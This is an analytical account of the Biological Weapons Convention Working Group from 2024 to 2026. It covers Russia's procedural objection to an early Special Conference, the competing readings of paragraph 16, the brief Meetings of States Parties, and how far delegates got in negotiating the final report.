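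Much of the speech was about the harm delay would do. He said that delegates had spent time and money so that the mechanisms could be working by 2025, and were now being told that they must first finish every item on the agenda. On that path, he said, the mechanisms would at best "be born old" one day. He said twice that developing countries would suffer most from the inertia. He asked whether states had learned nothing from COVID-19, and told them that success in disarmament was not a matter of "tactical brinkmanship". He closed with an apology, saying that he had believed the devil was only in the details but had since discovered it "in this very room".

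Nearly 40 statements followed, which UNODA describes as supporting the chair's proposal. Guthrie's account is a little more varied, with many speakers regretting the lost progress and wanting future work to build on what the group had achieved, and some asking why the objection had not come earlier. Bencini disagreed with Russia's reading of the text adopted under his presidency. The United Kingdom, also speaking for the United States, confirmed that a majority of states parties could still obtain a Special Conference, and France had a declaration ready for states that wanted to call one.

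Belgium, the last speaker, asked for an explanation on behalf of those "not privileged to partake" in the informal talks. By custom, delegates do not name in plenary a state that has objected in such talks. Nobody named the state, and it did not repeat its objection in the open. Meyer had reached the end of his list of speakers and closed the session. Russia, which had given no explanation in plenary, later claimed that it had raised its nameplate, the usual way of asking for the floor, before the gavel came down. Guthrie reports the claim without confirming it.

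The session also ended without a report. The group had routinely adopted its procedural report in August, but this time it did not adopt the draft that delegates had received on Thursday. The officers' terms were about to expire, and nobody had volunteered to chair the group in 2025. Guthrie wondered whether, without a chair, the Friends of the Chair could convince their governments that the work was still a good use of their time.

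### Twenty-five minutes on 16 December

The Meeting of States Parties, due to start the following Monday and last three days, had no chair either. The post rotates among three regional groups, and all three declined to fill it, according to Guthrie's *A minimal MSP and some reflections on the 2024 BWC meetings* (CBW Events, 2024). The Eastern European Group, whose turn it was, told the treaty's support unit on 22 October that it would not nominate anyone. The Western Group declined on 26 November and the non-aligned states on 13 December, the day the Working Group broke up.

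The job had little appeal. A year earlier, the same meeting had failed to adopt its rules of procedure or programme of work after Russia objected, and had discussed nothing of substance. In November 2024, procedural disputes had also disrupted meetings of another arms treaty, the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, and Guthrie thought this might have discouraged volunteers further.

Delegations from 126 states parties attended. Mélanie Régimbal, who heads UNODA's Geneva branch, opened the meeting on Monday morning and explained that it needed a chair because, without a formal decision on dates, nobody could book conference rooms for the Working Group in 2025. After less than four minutes she suspended the plenary so that the regional groups could confer. It later resumed for two minutes, but the groups had not found anyone to chair it.

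At 11:50 the plenary met again and appointed Yuri Sterk of Bulgaria by acclamation. His role was limited to helping states prepare and adopt a report, and the report recorded that this set no precedent. The sitting closed at 11:56. The afternoon plenary opened at 15:17, and at 15:30 the states adopted the report and ended the meeting. The meeting used about 25 of the 1,080 minutes available over three days. Finishing early saved no money, because the states had already paid for the room, its staff and the interpreters.

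The meeting's main result was a schedule for 2025, with the Working Group's sixth session from 11 to 22 August, its seventh from 8 to 12 December, and the next Meeting of States Parties from 15 to 17 December. The 2024 meeting adopted neither an agenda nor rules of procedure, and it did not take up the budget or the support unit's annual report. Under the route Guthrie had sketched in August, it would have received the Working Group's text and might have convened the Special Conference, but there was no text to receive.

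There was no general debate, but states could submit their statements for publication as working papers. The Russian foreign ministry published a statement dated the same day, *Statement by Konstantin Vorontsov* (Vorontsov, 2024). In it Vorontsov, the head of Russia's delegation, welcomed the joint work in the Working Group and listed a scientific advisory committee among Russia's own proposals for the treaty. He said his delegation was ready for "the closest cooperation" to achieve practical results, and did not mention the objection of 12 December.

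## Russia's objection, the replies to it and what followed

Vorontsov said nothing on the point, so other governments were arguing against a position that Russia had not explained in any open meeting. Russia's reasons have to be inferred from an observer's reports, other delegations' replies and Russia's general policy on the treaty.

### Who objected

There is little reason to doubt that Russia was the state that objected, though the public identification rests mainly on Guthrie, who was not in the closed talks. UNODA writes only that "One State party objected". Guthrie named Russia in CBW Events the next day and in several later reports. This account fits Russia's claim that it was asking for the floor when the session closed, just after Belgium appealed to the objecting state.

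No other state seems to have backed Russia publicly. Guthrie noted in CBW Events that none of its usual allies, including those in the BRICS group of large emerging economies, openly endorsed its action. Brazil, whose ambassador had written the proposal, is also a BRICS member.

Iran wanted much the same result but argued for it differently. On 10 December, two days before the talks collapsed, its delegation told the plenary that the group should carry out its mandate in a "balanced, thorough and full manner", and added, "Nothing is agreed until everything is agreed." CBW Events quotes the statement. States that hold this familiar negotiating principle can sometimes be bargained with. Russia's objection, by contrast, concerned what the 2022 decision allowed. If Russia was right, the decision did not permit a Special Conference on the mechanisms alone, however many states wanted one.

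Guthrie called Iran's position "substantive" and wrote that Russia's "came across as using procedural objections to prevent substantive discussion". He also criticised Iran's position, asking who would trust a car whose engine nobody had tested before the whole vehicle was assembled. Iran has kept to its position. In a later statement, its mission in Geneva asked for a comprehensive report that would strengthen all aspects of the treaty in a balanced way, and welcomed the 2022 decision to develop a cooperation mechanism.

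Vorontsov's statement of 16 December comes closest to setting out a Russian case. According to the foreign ministry's unofficial translation, he insisted that the treaty would work much better with "a universal, legally binding and non-discriminatory protocol covering all articles", including an effective verification mechanism. He claimed that the overwhelming majority of states parties agreed. Vorontsov did not make this argument, but a government with that aim could reasonably worry that creating the two bodies first would give the states that cared most about science advice or assistance what they wanted, and that they might then put less effort into a protocol.

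He spent much of his statement on other issues. He repeated Russia's allegation that the United States had supported a military biological programme in Ukraine, which the United States and Ukraine deny, and said the unresolved matter "hinders the work within the Convention framework". He also proposed mobile medical units, a procedure for investigating alleged breaches and a scientific committee, so Russia was evidently not against scientific advice as such.

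The two remaining explanations are that Russia wanted one large package and that it wanted to obstruct. Its policy on a protocol supports the first. The late timing of the objection supports the second, as do Russia's procedural objections at the annual meetings, which had already left the 2023 meeting without substance. Russia may have had both motives.

### Two readings of paragraph 16

Russia's reading has real support in the wording. Of the 2022 paragraphs on the Working Group and the mechanisms, only paragraph 16 provides for a future Special Conference. Under that paragraph, the group adopts "a report", in the singular, "at the completion of its work", and that report goes to the conference. Under paragraphs 18 and 19, the same group is to make recommendations on the mechanisms, but neither paragraph gives another route for delivering them. On this reading, a Special Conference can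 meet only after the group has finished its work and adopted its report.

Official documents from around that time do not contradict this. The BWC Implementation Support Unit's *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production and Stockpiling of Bacteriological* (2025), a background paper for a UN conference on the Middle East, describes the group as "also mandated" to make recommendations on the mechanisms. It then cites paragraph 16 as the procedure for the group's report, with no exception for the mechanisms. UNODA's programme for the December 2024 session scheduled paragraphs 8, 18 and 19 together for "overall consideration" on the last two days. Neither document was meant to settle the question, and "also" could just as well suggest a separate task.

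The first argument against Russia's objection is that the Review Conference dealt with the Working Group and the two mechanisms separately. It put the group in section B of its decisions and the mechanisms in sections D and E, as the BWC Working Group's October 2025 draft report records. Cooperation and science were already two of the group's seven topics under paragraph 8, so it is hard to see why the mechanisms needed their own paragraphs if they were simply part of that list. Those paragraphs require only that the group make "appropriate recommendations" before each mechanism is established. The group does not have to finish its work on verification or anything else first.

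The group's timetable gives some support to the same conclusion. Russia had joined the consensus on a schedule that, as Guthrie pointed out in CBW Events, set aside days for the mechanisms only in 2023 and 2024. But a schedule of when states will discuss a subject does not fix when they will decide on it.

The plan was not a surprise either. France (2023) told the states parties in December 2023 that they could finalise both mechanisms in 2024 if they worked faster. In August 2024 Italy's disarmament delegation (2024) said its "ideal goal" was a Special Conference that would approve both. It argued that if states agreed on one or two issues, they should formalise that agreement, because "any improvement is better than nothing" and holding out for the rest might leave them with nothing. Russia therefore had more than three months to explain why paragraph 16 ruled this out.

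CBW Events (2024) records a separate dispute in August 2024 over whether the Working Group could decide anything itself. Meyer's plan avoided that dispute by leaving the decision to a Special Conference.

Bencini rejected Russia's reading on 13 December. As president of the 2022 conference, he was the best-placed witness to how the text had come about. But he was also the leading advocate of the early harvest, so he was hardly neutral, and a former president has no power to issue a binding interpretation.

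The drafting history may explain why the wording has so little detail. In the last week of the 2022 conference, successive drafts on the review of science lost more and more detail as delegates looked for consensus, according to CBW Events' *The Sixth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2025). Paragraph 19 could well omit timing for this reason, in which case the omission does little to support either side.

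It is unclear from the text alone whether "its work" means every topic in the mandate or can mean a finished part of it, and whether the group may send recommendations to states before its final report. Paragraph 16 requires a report at the end and does not expressly forbid an earlier one. The group had adopted reports after its earlier sessions, but these were procedural and contained no recommendations.

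Bencini's reading seems better, because it gives paragraphs 18 and 19 a purpose of their own and still leaves paragraph 16 to govern the final report. Russia's reading is tenable, however, and it did not have to be better to succeed. The treaty has no court to settle such disputes, and the Working Group decides by consensus, so a state that objects to what the group is doing as beyond its mandate can withhold its agreement whether or not its argument is good.

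### The request that did not come

A majority of states parties could still ask for a Special Conference without Russia's consent, and France had its declaration ready for signature.

France does not appear to have published a list of signatories. The best available measure of support is a working paper, "On a Special Conference and the ICA and S&T mechanisms", in which a group of states set out their own interpretation of the mandate. CBW Events lists 39 sponsors, including France, Germany, Italy, Japan and the United States. It is unclear whether this paper grew out of the French declaration. Guthrie says the states submitted it to the December 2024 Meeting of States Parties as WP.21, but the United Nations' *Rapport de la Réunion des États parties de 2024* (2024) gives that number to a Chinese paper and lists no paper with these 39 sponsors.

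The 39 sponsors fell far short of the 94 needed at the time, and the threshold rose to 95 after Comoros and Kiribati joined the convention in 2025, bringing the number of states parties to 189. Most of the sponsors are European. None is African or Latin American, although Meyer had said that developing countries would suffer most from delay, and the United Kingdom is also absent. Nearly 40 delegations had spoken on 13 December, most of them in sympathy with the chair, but speaking for a proposal commits a government to much less than signing a request that Russia would regard as illegitimate.

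There is no public record that anyone submitted a request to the depositaries, and no Special Conference took place in 2025.

Guthrie's explanation in CBW Events is mostly that Russia could have refused consensus at the conference too, leaving the others to give up or vote. A vote on such a matter would have been unprecedented under the treaty, and most governments are wary of voting because they may be in the minority next time. Guthrie also asked whether, with other routes blocked, a vote might do less harm than taking the work to another forum and weakening the BWC, but few governments seem to have wanted to try one.

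The lack of a recommendation was another difficulty, because a Special Conference would have had to negotiate from Meyer's unfinished draft, which left the disputes over seats, payments and sanctions unresolved.

### Back to one package

Meyer and his vice-chairs agreed to stay on for 2025, which settled who would lead the talks. He then changed the order of work. In May he circulated a paper of possible elements, and on 28 July a "rolling text", a draft that negotiators revise as they go. It had recommendations on all seven topics but nothing on the mechanisms, which he handled separately in parallel.

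The sixth session, from 11 to 22 August 2025, worked mainly on the rolling text. On 1 October Meyer combined the two tracks in a draft final report. Annex I contains the recommendations on the seven topics, Annex II the cooperation mechanism and Annex III the science mechanism. The draft quotes paragraph 16 in full to explain where the report should go. Whether or not delegations accepted Russia's legal argument, the group was now working in the order Russia had demanded, leaving the mechanisms until after everything else.

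The working group did not meet the 2025 target. Its seventh session, from 8 to 12 December, closed at 17:49 on the last day as delegates were starting page 21 of a 29-page draft. Meyer said they had agreed on about half of it. In CBW Events' *Closure of WG7, some reflections, and on to the Meeting* (2025), Guthrie described much of the week as repetitive and singled out Iran for repeatedly proposing amendments that no other delegation had supported in earlier sessions. The revised draft was four pages longer than the one delegates had started with.

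The annual Meeting of States Parties followed on 15 December and lasted one day. Russia repeated its objections from the two previous years about the role of observers. The chair, Clare Walsh of Australia, suspended the session for 20 minutes, which became 90, and then announced that the meeting would be purely procedural. About a dozen delegations spoke and none explicitly supported Russia, according to CBW Events' *A brief Meeting of States Parties and a chance for more consultations* (2025).

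This time Meyer used the wasted days to hold informal consultations on the draft, with the room and interpreters that had already been paid for. Belgium pointed out that its experts had already gone home. Meyer suggested that they follow online, but Russia blocked the webcast, arguing that the talks were informal.

Verification had been the strongest practical reason not to wait for the whole package, but in 2026 it proved less of an obstacle than it had seemed. By the eighth session, from 9 to 13 February, delegates broadly agreed that the 2027 Review Conference should set up a new open-ended working group on compliance and verification. They still argued over its scope, according to CBW Events. The United States wanted to concentrate on Articles I and II, which cover the ban itself and the destruction of existing weapons, while many others wanted a wider remit, which for some included Article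 X.

The group could therefore complete its mandate by recommending that another group take up verification, without designing a verification system itself. The 2024 demand that the mechanisms wait until the group finished its work on verification looks odd in hindsight, because finishing came to mean passing most of that work on.

### What 93.5 per cent agreement means

In the drafts, green marks text that delegates have agreed in a formal session, and yellow marks text agreed only in informal consultations. Uncoloured text is still open, and square brackets enclose proposals that some delegations do not accept. At the February session, Meyer went through the yellow paragraphs and turned most green. He also limited speakers to three minutes per paragraph, with two more if they needed to respond to new wording.

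The ninth session, from 17 to 21 August 2026, did much of its work in five small groups, each on one cluster of disputes. On the final day delegates agreed the rest of the section on confidence-building, almost all the remaining points on verification, and new rules for filling vacancies on the science mechanism's Reporting Committee. They also agreed a paragraph on restrictions on transfers, except for one of its two sub-paragraphs. The group on the cooperation fund had nothing specific to report. The support unit calculated that 93.5 per cent of the text was then green or yellow, up from about half in December.

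The share of text agreed is a poor guide to how close the states were to a deal. Negotiators usually settle the easy paragraphs first, and the remaining 6.5 per cent included wording on trade restrictions, which had divided the states for years.

The agreed text is also not binding. Delegates accept each green paragraph *ad referendum*, which here means on the assumption that they will later agree the whole document. If they do not, every state is free to go back on any part of it. A government can therefore accept a paragraph on the science mechanism in August and reject the whole report in December over sanctions without breaking any commitment. Even an adopted report would contain only recommendations, and the mechanisms would not exist until a conference of states parties decided to create them.

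On 21 August, his last working day in Geneva, Bencini was still optimistic and spoke of "huge progress", but he warned that without agreement "the whole process risks imploding". He said states would then be back where they were in 2021, because they were not going to repeat the work. CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026) reports his remarks. In it, Guthrie notes that only five working days remained before the mandate expired. Guthrie had seen negotiators reach last-minute compromises under tight deadlines, but had also seen talks fail because too much was left for the final days.

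Individual delegates were already quietly discussing another forum. One obvious candidate was the 1925 Geneva Protocol, which has no equivalent of the Convention's Article X on cooperation. States could discuss science advice there without balancing it against a cooperation mechanism, but governments that mainly want cooperation would then have a reason to stay away.

### The tenth session

The last scheduled session opened in Geneva on 7 December 2026 and was due to end on 11 December. In a video address on the opening day, UN Secretary-General António Guterres warned that artificial intelligence and advances in biotechnology were making it easier and quicker to use biology as a weapon. The Brussels Times' *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons* (2026) reports that he also said the treaty still lacks a permanent body to assess science, a dedicated mechanism for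 cooperation and a way to verify compliance. Meyer had hoped to have the first two running by 2025.

Guterres urged delegates to agree on the report that week, so that it could go to the Review Conference in 2027 and states could implement it "without delay". Hürriyet Daily News' *AI boosting biological weapons threat* recounts that he also asked them to give the new mechanisms enough people and money. He no longer spoke of a Special Conference. Even on Russia's reading, paragraph 16 would still allow one once the group had adopted its report, but it would save little time because the Review Conference was due within a year. When the session opened, the group had not yet adopted the report, and neither mechanism existed.
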